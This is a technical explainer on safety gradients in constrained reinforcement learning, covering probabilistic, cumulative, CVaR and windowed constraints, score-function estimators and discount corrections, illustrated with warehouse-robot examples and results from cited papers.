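# Safety gradients that can be added to different policy-based reinforcement learning algorithms

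## What a safety gradient is, and how it can be separated from the learner

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot, a game player or a language model, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase future rewards. Training on reward alone can produce risky behaviour. For example, a robot rewarded only for speed gets no penalty for coming too close to people. Safe reinforcement learning therefore adds a second requirement, such as a limit on collisions. A safety gradient is the derivative of a chosen measure of safety with respect to the agent's adjustable parameters. It gives the direction in which to change those parameters to make the agent safer.

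Some researchers have derived safety gradients whose formulas contain no terms specific to any one training algorithm. If such a gradient worked with every algorithm, an engineer could simply add safety to a well-tested training method.

### A robot at a fork

A warehouse robot carries parcels from a shelf to a packing desk. At each moment it is in a state (its position, its speed, what its sensors detect) and takes an action (a motor command). One trip is an episode. The robot receives a reward at each step, and the return is the total reward over the trip. The policy gives the probability of each action in each state. It is usually a neural network, whose weights are the parameters $\theta$. The learner is the reinforcement learning algorithm that updates those parameters. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) covers these standard terms in full.

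In a simplified version of the trip, the robot makes only one decision. At a fork, it can take a shortcut through a narrow aisle, for a return of 10, or a detour, for a return of 6. It scrapes a shelf on one in five shortcut trips and never on the detour. A scrape doesn't slow the robot down. The policy has a single parameter, $\theta$, and takes the shortcut with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At the start $\theta = 0$, so $p$ is one half and the average return is 8.

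### The constrained problem

Write $J(\theta)$ for the expected return and $C(\theta)$ for the measure of safety, with larger values safer. The constrained problem is

$$\max_\theta J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\theta) \ge c,$$

where $c$ is the safety limit. Suppose the warehouse demands that at least 95% of trips pass without a scrape. The share of clean trips is $C = 1 - 0.2p$, so the robot may take the shortcut on at most a quarter of its trips. The best permitted policy does exactly that and earns 7 on average, against 10 for a robot that ignores the limit. A requirement of this kind, on the probability that a whole episode is safe, is a probabilistic constraint. Much of the literature uses a cumulative constraint instead, which limits the expected total cost of an episode.

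The usual way to handle the limit is to fold it into the objective. The Lagrangian

$$L(\theta,\lambda) = J(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(C(\theta) - c\big)$$

contains a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, which sets the weight of safety against reward. Its derivative with respect to the policy's parameters is $\nabla J + \lambda \nabla C$: the reward gradient plus a weighted safety gradient. The limit $c$ has dropped out of this expression, so it can influence the policy only through the choice of $\lambda$.

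Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) point out in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that a fixed $\lambda$ is not guaranteed in general to reproduce the solution of the constrained problem. In the fork example, expected return rises by 4 per unit of $p$, while safety falls by 0.2. The Lagrangian is therefore largest when the robot always takes the shortcut if $\lambda$ is below 20, and when it never does if $\lambda$ is above 20. At exactly 20, every policy scores the same. No value of $\lambda$ singles out the policy that takes the shortcut a quarter of the time, which is one reason many methods adjust the multiplier during training.

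### The score-function identity

To use the Lagrangian, a learner needs an estimate of $\nabla C$ from trips the robot has actually made. Let $\tau$ stand for a whole episode, with all its states and actions, and let $g(\tau)$ be any bounded number that one can compute from it. It could be the return, the number of scrapes, or an indicator that equals 1 for a clean trip and 0 otherwise. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove the identity at this level of generality:

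$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[g(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, g(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the action taken at step $t$. The gradient of its logarithm is the score function, which points in the direction that makes that action more likely. We can estimate the safety gradient by running some episodes, adding up the scores in each, multiplying each sum by $g$, and averaging the results.

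The proof takes only a few steps. The probability of an episode is a product,

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \eta(s_0) \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

in which $\eta$ is the distribution of starting states and $P$ describes the environment's dynamics, that is, how one state follows from another. The expectation of $g$ is the sum (or integral) of $p_\theta(\tau)\,g(\tau)$ over all episodes. Differentiating it uses the rule $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and neither $\log \eta$ nor $\log P$ contains $\theta$, so their derivatives are zero. Only the policy's scores remain.

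The fork example confirms the result. The score of the shortcut is $1-p$ and the score of the detour is $-p$, which are initially ½ and −½. Suppose the robot makes 100 trips, 50 by each route, and scrapes a shelf on ten of the shortcut trips. The 40 clean shortcut trips contribute ½ each and the 50 detours contribute −½ each. The ten scraped trips contribute nothing, because $g$ is zero. The average is (20 − 25)/100 = −0.05. Differentiating $1 - 0.2p$ directly gives the same value, but requires knowing that one shortcut trip in five goes wrong, which the estimate from trips doesn't require.

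The score function estimator is older than most of the algorithms that rely on it. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* dates the first proposals to the 1960s. The estimator needs only a single simulation, whereas the alternative of changing each parameter slightly in turn and simulating again is too slow for a large network. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) also lists the names likelihood ratio method and REINFORCE estimator.

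Estimates of this kind are noisy, and the standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from $g$. The baseline can be any quantity that does not depend on the action being scored. Subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged because action probabilities sum to one for every $\theta$, so the score has an average of zero. At the fork, shortcut trips contribute 10 × ½ = 5 to the reward gradient and detours contribute 6 × (−½) = −3. These average to 1 but scatter widely. With the average return of 8 as the baseline, shortcuts contribute 2 × ½ = 1 and detours contribute (−2) × (−½) = 1, so every trip gives the correct gradient. The differences from the baseline, +2 and −2, are the advantages of the two actions. In a realistic task the average return from each state is unknown, so the learner trains a second network, the critic, to estimate it. The baseline then reduces the noise but does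 not remove all of it.

Murphy writes a family of policy gradients in one form, as an expected sum over steps of a score multiplied by a weight. The weight can be the return, the return minus a baseline, or an advantage from a critic. A safety gradient has the same form, but its weight is based on safety instead of reward.

For the identity to hold, Mestres and colleagues require that the log-probabilities be continuously differentiable, that $g$ be bounded, and that the scores stay bounded near each value of $\theta$. The Gaussian policies common in robotics break the last condition because an extreme action can have an arbitrarily large score, but cutting off the extremes fixes this. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (Schwab, 2026) makes explicit the further condition that $g$ must not contain $\theta$. If the safety measure includes, say, the randomness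 of the policy in each state, the product rule adds a second term, the expected derivative of $g$.

### Why the safety term can come apart from the learner

The dynamics drop out of the formula, but they still affect the answer because they determine how often each kind of episode appears in the sample. An engineer therefore needs only sampled trips, not a model of friction or shelf positions.

The learner does not appear in the safety gradient because the derivation never uses it. $\mathbb{E}[g]$ is a function of $\theta$, and its gradient at a given $\theta$ is the same regardless of which algorithm produced that $\theta$ or how it is updated next.

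This lets a designer treat a safe learning method as four choices: the safety quantity, the estimator of its gradient, the rule for combining that gradient with the reward gradient, and the learner. Two existing systems make these choices quite differently.

| Choice | Chen and colleagues: simulated lunar lander | Mestres and colleagues: humanoid robot |
|---|---|---|
| Safety quantity | Probability that speed stays under a threshold throughout the episode | Expected discounted cost, with a higher cost for unsafe states |
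| Gradient estimator | Scores weighted by the safety of the episode, or partly by an estimate of future safety | Actor-critic estimate, which relies on a learned critic |
| Combining rule | Weighted sum, with a multiplier that changes during training | A small optimization problem at each update, which stays as close to the reward direction as the constraint allows |
| Learner | Plain stochastic gradient ascent | PPO |

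The choices are separable in theory, but one can restrict another in practice. Mestres and colleagues prove their results for probabilistic constraints too, but they used a cumulative cost on their robots. The all-or-nothing indicator needed for a probabilistic constraint tended to stall learning, possibly because its signal was sparse.

### What "algorithm independence" means

The claim that a safety gradient can be independent of the learning algorithm comes from work on probabilistic constraints. In *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022) gave what they believed was the first explicit gradient for such a constraint and wrote that various policy-based algorithms could use it. In a 2023 follow-up, Chen and colleagues added a less noisy version and described both as having "inherent algorithm independence".

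The claim makes most sense against the problem they wanted to solve. With a cumulative constraint, an engineer can add a bonus to the reward for every safe step and hand the result to any off-the-shelf learner. The probability that a whole episode is safe is not a sum over steps, so a per-step bonus does not represent it. Without a gradient for that probability, they argue, the standard learners could not run on the problem at all. In the introduction to the follow-up they name seven:

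- REINFORCE, which learns from complete episodes;
- PPO (proximal policy optimization), which discourages large changes to the policy in any one update;
- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) and SAC (soft actor-critic), which reuse stored data from earlier policies;
- CQL (conservative Q-learning), designed for learning from a fixed dataset;
- CSC (conservative safety critics) and constrained Q-learning, which build safety into learned value estimates.

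The paper later also mentions TRPO (trust region policy optimization), a forerunner of PPO. The safety gradient is independent in the sense that it depends only on the policy and the episodes, so any of these methods could in principle take it as an input.

Their experiments cover far fewer algorithms than the list. In the 2022 paper, Chen and colleagues note that they used only Monte Carlo methods, which learn from an episode only after it ends. The 2023 experiments use that paper's own training procedure and include DDPG only for comparison, once without a constraint and once with a cumulative constraint.

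The claim has three versions, from weakest to strongest. The first is that the formula is the same for every learner. The second is that the same estimator, meaning the computation on sampled data, works in every learner. The third is that a learner keeps its theoretical guarantees with the safety term added. The identity establishes only the first, and the later sections test the other two.

The shared formula requires a policy with differentiable action probabilities. DDPG trains a deterministic policy, which outputs one action and no probabilities, so there is no score function to compute. The safety of such a policy may still have a gradient, but an engineer has to compute it another way. Constrained Q-learning selects actions by comparing learned values, so it has no separate policy network to which the gradient could apply.

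The claim about estimators breaks down sooner, because the expectation in the identity is over episodes from the current policy, and many learners train on older data. If the 100 trips in the fork example came from an earlier policy that took the shortcut 80% of the time, there would be 64 clean shortcuts and 20 detours, and the same recipe would give (32 − 10)/100 = +0.22. This has the wrong sign, so a learner following it to improve safety would take the shortcut more often. Weighting each trip by how much more or less likely it is under the current policy restores −0.05. This changes the code that estimates the gradient, but not the gradient itself. Over a long episode, the weight becomes a product of one probability ratio per step. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) uses an estimator of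 this kind for stored data.

Small modifications inside a learner can do similar damage. Some methods for training language models divide each episode's contribution by its length. Schwab constructs a case with three outcomes: a 100-step failure with probability 10%, a one-step success with probability 10%, and a 100-step success with probability 80%. Dividing by length gives the short success a hundred times the weight of either other outcome. The expected update then raises the policy's internal score for the short success and lowers the scores for the other two, but it lowers the long success more than the failure. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, failure is more likely than before. This happens even with an exact baseline and fresh data, at every batch size of two or more. Schwab's example concerns task success, but the algebra is the same if "success" means "no safety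 violation". Such a learner could therefore turn a correct safety gradient into an update that makes the agent less safe. Schwab built the example to show the effect, so it doesn't establish how often the effect occurs in real training.

Guarantees are even more fragile, because each one is proved for a particular update under particular assumptions. Chen and colleagues prove convergence for a version of their method that nearly solves for the best policy before each change of the multiplier, but in their experiments they update the policy only once before each change. An earlier safety guarantee for Mestres and colleagues' method required unbiased estimates, so it did not carry over to PPO, whose estimates are biased. They proved a weaker guarantee that, with high probability, the safety violation during training stays within a margin that depends on the bias and on sampling error. The size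 of that margin matters a great deal in practice, but they have no tight bound on the bias for the estimators used on their robots.

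## Choosing which safety quantity to constrain

The score-function identity works for almost any measure of safety, so the designer must choose one that fits the task. Different measures can rank the same two robots in opposite orders. Suppose a time step counts as unsafe whenever the warehouse robot touches a shelf. Robot A brushes a shelf for one step on half its trips. Robot B touches a shelf on 5% of its trips, but drags along it for 10 steps each time.

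| Constraint | Quantity it limits | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Expected unsafe steps per trip | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probabilistic | Probability of any unsafe step | 50% | 5% |
| Percentile | Probability of more than 5 unsafe steps | 0% | 5% |
| CVaR | Average unsafe steps in the worst 5% of trips | 1 | 10 |
| Windowed | Expected number of six-step windows with an unsafe step | 3 | 0.75 |

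Robot B is safer if any contact ruins the parcel, but Robot A may be safer if longer contact does more damage.

Percentile and CVaR limits suit the second kind of harm. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a limit on the probability that the total cost of an episode exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of zero and a cost of 1 per unsafe step, this is the probabilistic constraint again. A percentile limit ignores how far the cost goes beyond the threshold, whereas CVaR (conditional value at risk) takes this into account. For a total cost $Z$ with quantile function $F_Z^{-1}$, *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) defines it as

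$$\text{CVaR}_\epsilon[Z] = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\int_{1-\epsilon}^{1} F_Z^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau,$$

the average cost of the worst share $\epsilon$ of episodes. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts this quantity in place of the expected cost and leaves the rest of the constrained problem as it was. The drawback is that few episodes carry information about the tail. At $\epsilon$ = 5%, only about five trips in a hundred do.

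Most work on safety gradients concerns cumulative and probabilistic constraints and how they relate. *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Paternain, 2024) proposes the windowed constraint as a compromise between the two.

### Limiting unsafe steps to guarantee a safe episode

A cumulative constraint is easy to add to a standard learner, but it can guarantee much less safety than it seems to. A robot that must be safe on 95% of its steps may be unsafe for 10 steps of every 200-step trip, and so never complete a trip safely. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) point out that this kind of average safety is necessary but not sufficient for whole-episode safety, and they propose a much tighter limit.

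Number the steps of an episode from 0 to $T$, and let $u_t$ equal 1 if step $t$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Then

$$P(\text{some step is unsafe}) \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{T} P(u_t = 1) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} u_t\Big].$$

The inequality is the union bound, or Boole's inequality. It holds because the left side counts an unsafe episode once, while the right side counts it once for every unsafe step. If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$, the whole episode is therefore safe with probability at least $1-\delta$. This requires neither a model of the dynamics nor independence between steps. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that most earlier work relies on approximations or assumptions, such as a conservative additive bound, instead of handling the whole-episode probability directly.

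Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to $\delta$ is stricter when violations last longer. This expected number equals the probability of a violation multiplied by the average number of unsafe steps in an episode that has one. If the designer accepts violations in $\delta = 5\%$ of episodes and each violation lasts 10 steps, the limit of 0.05 unsafe steps per episode allows violations in only 0.5% of episodes, a tenth of what the designer accepted.

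In the earlier example, a robot that takes the shortcut with probability $p$ scrapes a shelf on $0.2p$ of its trips. The probabilistic constraint limits this to 0.05, so the robot can take the shortcut a quarter of the time and earn 7. If each scrape lasts 10 steps, the expected number of unsafe steps is $2p$. Limiting that number to 0.05 instead means $p$ can be at most 0.025. The best return is then 6.1, barely above the 6 that the robot earns by always taking the detour.

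Raising the limit to 0.5 to compensate for violations that last about 10 steps would allow Robot B, as intended, but also Robot A, which violates the requirement on half of its trips. The average length of a violation also depends on the policy, so it can change as soon as training starts to optimize the policy under the new limit.

Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how much return the substitution can cost (Theorem 1 of their 2023 paper). Write $J^*_{\text{prob}}$ for the best return under the probabilistic constraint and $J^*_{\text{cum}}$ for the best return under the tight cumulative limit. Then

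$$J^*_{\text{cum}} \;\le\; J^*_{\text{prob}} \;\le\; J^*_{\text{cum}} + \lambda^*\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1},$$

where $\lambda^*$ is the optimal multiplier of the cumulative problem. The left inequality follows from the union bound, since every policy that meets the tight limit also meets the probabilistic constraint.

The right inequality uses the fact that an unsafe episode has at most $T+1$ unsafe steps. A policy that is unsafe in at most a share $\delta$ of episodes is therefore unsafe on at most a share $\delta$ of its steps. Loosening the tight limit from $\delta/(T+1)$ to $\delta$ would thus admit every policy that the probabilistic constraint admits. The multiplier $\lambda^*$ is the rate at which the best return rises as the tight limit is loosened. Under the theorem's assumptions, this rate never increases as the limit loosens, so the total gain is at most $\lambda^*$ times the difference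 between the two limits.

The main assumption is that the policy's parameters can represent every possible policy. If a neural network can only approximate them, the right side gains an error term. The multiplier must also come from a constraint on the share of safe steps. An engineer who instead penalizes the number of unsafe steps must multiply $\lambda^*$ by $T+1$ before using the formula.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose a trip in the fork example takes 100 steps. Each extra percentage point of safe steps then lowers the return by 2, so $\lambda^*$ is 200, and the theorem implies that the best probabilistic return is between 6.1 and 16. The true value is 7, and no policy in the example can achieve a return above 10.

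Chen and colleagues observe that the two problems coincide when $\delta$ is zero, although the multiplier depends on $\delta$. In a simulated navigation task with five obstacles, the gap that the theorem allows shrank as they required more safety. In another version, with one large obstacle and a less suitable policy class, the gap did not clearly shrink.

The navigation task also gives their cleanest comparison of the constraints. They trained policies for each constraint with the same plain gradient method and a range of fixed safety weights, then measured the share of fully safe episodes over 500 test runs. At equal safety, policies trained with the probabilistic formulation generally earned more reward.

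Their other comparisons are harder to interpret. On the lunar lander, with a target of 95%, the cumulative version was safe in 89.0% of test episodes and the simplest probabilistic version in 93.3%, at similar returns. A policy that satisfied the tight cumulative limit would have been at least 95% safe, so either training failed to meet the limit or the limit was looser. In the CarGoal1 task of Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated tasks, their method had a return of 14.6 with 99.1% safety, while DDPG with a cumulative constraint had a return of 7.9 with 89.4% safety. They attribute the difference to Theorem 1, but the two methods also use different learners, so the comparison doesn't isolate the constraint's effect.

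### Charging a cost only at the first violation

The union bound is loose because it counts an episode once for every unsafe step in it. Counting only the first unsafe step makes the bound exact. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026) do this in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, building on earlier work with finite horizons.

Add a flag $f_t$ to the state. It equals 1 as long as every step up to $t$ has been safe, and drops to 0 permanently at the first violation. Then charge the cost

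$$v_t = f_{t-1} - f_t,$$

which is 1 at the first unsafe step and 0 at all others. If the episode starts in a safe state, the costs add up to $f_0 - f_T = 1 - f_T$. This is 1 if the episode contains a violation and 0 if it does not, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t\Big] = P(\text{some step is unsafe}).$$

The violation probability is thus a cumulative cost, and limiting it to $\delta$ gives exactly the probabilistic constraint. At the fork, a 10-step scrape now adds 1 to the cost instead of 10. The expected cost is $0.2p$, so the robot can again take the shortcut on a quarter of its trips and earn 7.

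This weakens Chen and colleagues' argument for a special safety gradient, because the probability of a safe episode becomes a sum over steps once the state records whether a violation has occurred. PPO or SAC can then handle $v_t$ with an ordinary cost critic. Chen and colleagues' gradient is still correct, but these algorithms can use a probabilistic constraint without it.

The flag must be part of the state given to the policy and the critic. Without it, the same contact with a shelf would have a cost of 1 on one trip and 0 on another, depending on events missing from the critic's input. The best action can also depend on the flag. According to *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023), an optimal policy for a probabilistic constraint needs this binary flag and can be built by mixing two deterministic policies. The solution at the fork is a simple case that mixes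 "always shortcut" and "always detour" in a ratio of one to three.

Enlarging the state also has a theoretical benefit. Chen and colleagues show that the Lagrangian version of their problem overstates the best achievable return by at most $\lambda^*\delta T/(T+1)$, the same amount as in Theorem 1. Cordiano and colleagues prove that this gap is zero with the enlarged state, for systems that run forever and satisfy certain continuity conditions. But over an unlimited horizon, such a constraint is feasible only if the chance of a first violation at step $t$ shrinks fast enough that its sum over all steps stays below $\delta$. Their algorithm uses dynamic programming with a model of the system, so their results don't show how well the first-violation cost works in a model-free learner such as PPO.

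The exact constraint also has a drawback. Once the first violation has dropped the flag, later violations don't count, so a robot that has scraped one shelf has no safety reason to avoid the next. A policy may even fail deliberately to reduce its cost. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with two actions. One has zero cost and is always unsafe, and the other has a cost of 1 and is safe half of the time. If the required safety is 25%, the lowest-cost permitted policy chooses each action half of the time, even though always choosing the second would be safe 50% of the time. In the paper's simulated delivery task, a robot with a required success rate of 60% likewise sometimes gave up on the delivery to save energy.

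Schmid and colleagues propose to minimize only the cost of safe episodes. In the delivery task, this lowered the average cost of a successful trip from 21.8 to 19.7 across 1,000 simulations. The method requires adding a second variable, the cost so far, to the state, and it may make failed trips more costly. Schmid and colleagues recommend it for irreversible failures, such as a drone crash, where the cost of the failed episode, such as battery use, hardly matters.

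For a requirement such as "95% of trips without a scrape", the first-violation cost is the natural starting point because it matches the requirement exactly and needs only one extra bit of state. If continued contact does further damage, the designer can add a separate cumulative limit on unsafe steps. Ending the episode at the first violation also ensures that the cost is counted only once, but it cuts off later rewards, so the agent gains by failing early when those rewards would have been negative.

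### Correcting for the discount

All of these derivations sum costs without discounting. Most learners instead multiply the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Later violations then count for less, so the union bound no longer gives the guarantee. Mestres and colleagues derive the correction in Proposition 4 of their paper.

Their cost is $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ for an unsafe step and $-\delta/(T+1)$ for a safe one, and the constraint requires the expected discounted total to be at most zero. This is the same as

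$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t u_t\Big] \le \frac{\delta}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t.$$

No step has a weight below $\gamma^T$. The undiscounted number of unsafe steps is therefore at most $\gamma^{-T}$ times the discounted number. Combining this with the union bound gives

$$P(\text{some step is unsafe}) \le \delta\,\kappa(\gamma), \qquad \kappa(\gamma) = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T}\gamma^{-k}.$$

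Without discounting, $\kappa$ is 1 and the original guarantee holds. With discounting, $\kappa$ grows roughly exponentially once the episode is much longer than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Mestres and colleagues used a discount of 0.99 in all their experiments. Their humanoid and drone episodes last 10 seconds, with 50 decisions per second for the humanoid and 100 for the drone. The formula gives the following values.

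| Case | Steps | $\delta$ | Discount | $\kappa$ | Bound on violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 500 | 5% | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| Illustration | 500 | 5% | 0.999 | 1.30 | 6.5% |
| Illustration | 500 | 5% | 0.99 | 29.9 | 150%, so no guarantee |
| Humanoid | 500 | 10% | 0.99 | 29.9 | 299%, so no guarantee |
| Drone | 1,000 | 5% | 0.99 | 2,293 | over 11,000%, so no guarantee |

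The guarantee is empty at a discount factor of 0.99 partly because the constraint itself permits unsafe behavior. In the 500-step illustration, the right side of the constraint allows a discounted cost of 0.0099, and an unsafe final step has a discounted cost of only 0.0066. A robot that ends every episode with an unsafe step would therefore satisfy the constraint.

The real robots could still have been safe. Mestres and colleagues measured low violation rates in simulation, and they describe their theoretical guarantees as loose compared with the safety achieved. Two features of their training help explain the difference. They used a smoothed cost that also penalizes safe states close to the boundary, which makes the constraint stricter. Their code also splits experience into segments of 24 or 32 steps and discounts within each segment, so a violation late in an episode does not count less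 than an early one. At these settings, the evidence for the robots' safety therefore comes from the measurements, not from Proposition 4.

Mestres and colleagues suggest dividing the allowance per step by $\kappa$ to restore the guarantee. The total discounted allowance then becomes $\delta\gamma^T$, which is 0.00033 in the 500-step illustration. This is small enough to control violations at the very end, but it restricts early ones severely. An unsafe first step counts as 1, with no discount, so it may occur in only about one episode in 3,000.

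The first-violation cost has the same problem if the learner discounts it, since a first violation at the last step again counts for only 0.0066. Cordiano and colleagues discount only the performance cost, not the safety cost, and track the discount with an extra state variable. In a finite episode, a designer can do something similar by giving the cost critic its own discount, equal or very close to 1. The longer sums are harder to estimate, however, and Mestres and colleagues report that a discount below 1, together with the smoothed cost, worked better in practice. In a 500-step task, raising the discount from 0.99 to 0.999 already lowers the bound from 150% to 6.5%.

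### Rewarding runs of safe steps

Chen and Paternain looked for a middle way between the two main constraints, since the gradient of the whole-episode probability is noisy in long episodes. Their constraint counts safe windows, each made of $N+1$ consecutive states:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=N}^{T}\;\prod_{k=t-N}^{t}(1-u_k)\Big] \ge T+1-N-\delta.$$

The product is 1 if all states in the window are safe and 0 otherwise. With $N = 0$, each window is a single state and the formula is the tight cumulative limit. With $N = T$, the only window is the whole episode and the formula is the probabilistic constraint.

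For every $N$ in between, Chen and Paternain prove that a policy satisfying this limit is safe for the whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof applies the same union bound to windows instead of steps. There are $T+1-N$ windows, and if the expected number of unsafe ones is at most $\delta$, the probability that at least one window is unsafe is also at most $\delta$.

However, a short window gives a more conservative guarantee than the cumulative limit it was meant to improve on, so the threshold does not move smoothly from one extreme to the other. If the windows are short, a 10-step violation in the middle of an episode makes $10+N$ of them unsafe. With $N = 5$ that is 15 windows, so for $\delta$ = 5% only 0.33% of episodes may contain such a violation, compared with 0.5% under the cumulative limit and 5% under the probabilistic constraint.

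The algorithm does not use this threshold. At each step it adds a bonus of $\lambda$ to the reward if the last $N+1$ states were all safe, and passes the result to an ordinary learner. Whatever the value of $N$, it then raises $\lambda$ if any state in the episode was unsafe and lowers it slightly if all were safe, so these changes cancel out only when 95% of episodes are safe. For learners that reuse old data, the stored bonuses use outdated values of $\lambda$. The experiments therefore compare three ways of rewarding safety with the same target, not three different constraints.

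Chen and Paternain tested $N = 5$ on six simulated robot tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym, in which a ball or a car must run along a track, move in a circle or reach a series of goals. Episodes had a horizon of 200 steps. Training ran for 3,000 iterations, using PPO in five tasks and TD3, a successor of DDPG, in CarReach. Each cell below shows the return, followed by the share of fully safe episodes.

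| Task | No constraint | Single steps ($N=0$) | Windows ($N=5$) | Whole episode ($N=T$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 1,335.5 / 0.00 | 373.8 / 0.60 | 379.9 / 0.87 | 3.1 / 0.61 |
| BallCircle | 204.0 / 0.17 | 103.3 / 0.63 | 142.9 / 0.84 | 18.1 / 0.81 |
| BallReach | 6.3 / 0.32 | 0.9 / 0.66 | 1.5 / 0.80 | −0.7 / 0.76 |
| CarRun | 515.7 / 0.00 | 240.7 / 0.56 | 230.3 / 0.88 | 71.2 / 0.87 |
| CarCircle | 86.1 / 0.55 | 54.9 / 0.75 | 63.7 / 0.82 | 26.9 / 0.96 |
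| CarReach | 4.5 / 0.71 | 1.2 / 0.89 | 1.7 / 0.88 | 0.0 / 0.97 |

The windowed bonus balanced safety and return clearly better than the single-step bonus in most tasks. In BallRun, safety rose from 0.60 to 0.87 at almost the same return. Compared with the whole-episode bonus, the windowed bonus earned more in all six tasks and was safer in four. Chen and Paternain slightly overstate these results. They say the windowed method earned a higher return than both alternatives in CarRun, but the single-step bonus earned more. They also say it was safer than the single-step bonus in CarReach, but its safety was marginally lower.

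The target probability of a safe episode was 0.95, and only two of the 18 constrained results reached it. Both used the whole-episode bonus, in CarCircle and CarReach, and had low returns. The windowed method ended between 0.80 and 0.88, so it violated the safety requirement in 12% to 20% of episodes instead of the permitted 5%. In the 16 results below the target, the update rule would on average still have been raising the multiplier when training stopped. The constrained problem was therefore not yet solved, although Chen and Paternain describe the values as those upon convergence. Their reported spreads cover the last 100 points of a running average, so they don't show how much the results would vary between independent training runs.

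The poor returns of the whole-episode bonus may come more from its timing than from the probabilistic constraint itself. The learner receives the bonus only at the last step, and the robot's position and velocity don't reveal whether an earlier violation has already lost it. A first-violation cost with a flag has the same total effect, but it arrives when the violation happens, and the critic can predict it from the state. The short window has part of this advantage, since its bonus stops as soon as a violation occurs and resumes soon afterwards. Chen and Paternain did not test a first-violation cost, so their results don't show whether windows would still be useful alongside one.

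## Deriving and estimating the gradient of the safety probability

A designer who has chosen a probabilistic constraint can differentiate the safety probability directly. Chen and colleagues give two estimators of this gradient, called safe policy gradients (SPGs). SPG-REINFORCE uses only the outcome of each episode, while SPG-Actor-Critic replaces part of that outcome with a prediction. Both are correct on average, but they can need thousands of episodes for an accurate enough average. Adding a baseline, which neither formula includes, often reduces that number far more than switching estimators.

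One example runs through this section. An episode starts in a safe state and has 20 steps. At each step the policy takes a risky action with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta}) = 0.2$ and a cautious action otherwise. The risky action makes the next state unsafe with probability 0.05, and the cautious action never does. The episode continues after a violation. Each step is therefore safe with probability $1-0.05p = 0.99$, which gives

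$$P(\text{safe}) = (1-0.05p)^{20} = 0.99^{20} \approx 0.818,$$

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}P(\text{safe}) = -20 \times 0.05 \times p(1-p) \times 0.99^{19} \approx -0.132.$$

The derivative is negative because increasing $\theta$ makes the risky action more likely. The learner must estimate −0.132 from sampled episodes, without knowing that the risky action fails 5% of the time.

### SPG-REINFORCE

As before, $u_t$ equals 1 if step $t$ is unsafe, and the flag $f_t$ equals 1 as long as every step up to $t$ has been safe. For the whole episode,

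$$f_T = \prod_{t=0}^{T}(1-u_t), \qquad P(\text{safe}) = \mathbb{E}[f_T].$$

The score-function identity holds for any bounded number computed from an episode, so it holds for $f_T$:

$$\nabla_\theta P(\text{safe}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[f_T \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The sum stops at $T-1$ because the action at step $T$ takes effect only after the last safety check. To get the SPG-REINFORCE estimate, the learner runs one episode and evaluates the expression inside the expectation.

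In their 2022 paper, Chen and colleagues reached this formula by a longer route that works through the episode one step at a time. Let $G_t$ equal 1 if all states from step $t$ to the end are safe, and 0 otherwise, and write $\psi_t$ for the score of the action at step $t$. The parameters affect the chance of a safe future from $s_{t-1}$ in two ways: through the next action and through all the actions after it. The product rule separates the two effects:

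$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[G_t\mid s_{t-1}] = \mathbb{E}\big[G_t\,\psi_{t-1}\mid s_{t-1}\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(1-u_t)\,\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[G_{t+1}\mid s_t]\mid s_{t-1}\big].$$

The last term contains the same kind of gradient as the left side, one step later, so we can substitute the formula into itself. Each substitution adds the score of one more action. The factors $1-u_t$ multiply together, so that in the end every score is weighted by the safety of the whole episode. Mestres and colleagues obtain the same result in a few lines, as a special case of a likelihood-ratio method from 1990.

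In the example, the score is 0.8 for a risky action and −0.2 for a cautious one. An episode with $k$ risky actions therefore has a total score of $0.8k - 0.2(20-k) = k-4$. The SPG-REINFORCE estimate is $k-4$ if the episode was safe and 0 if it was not.

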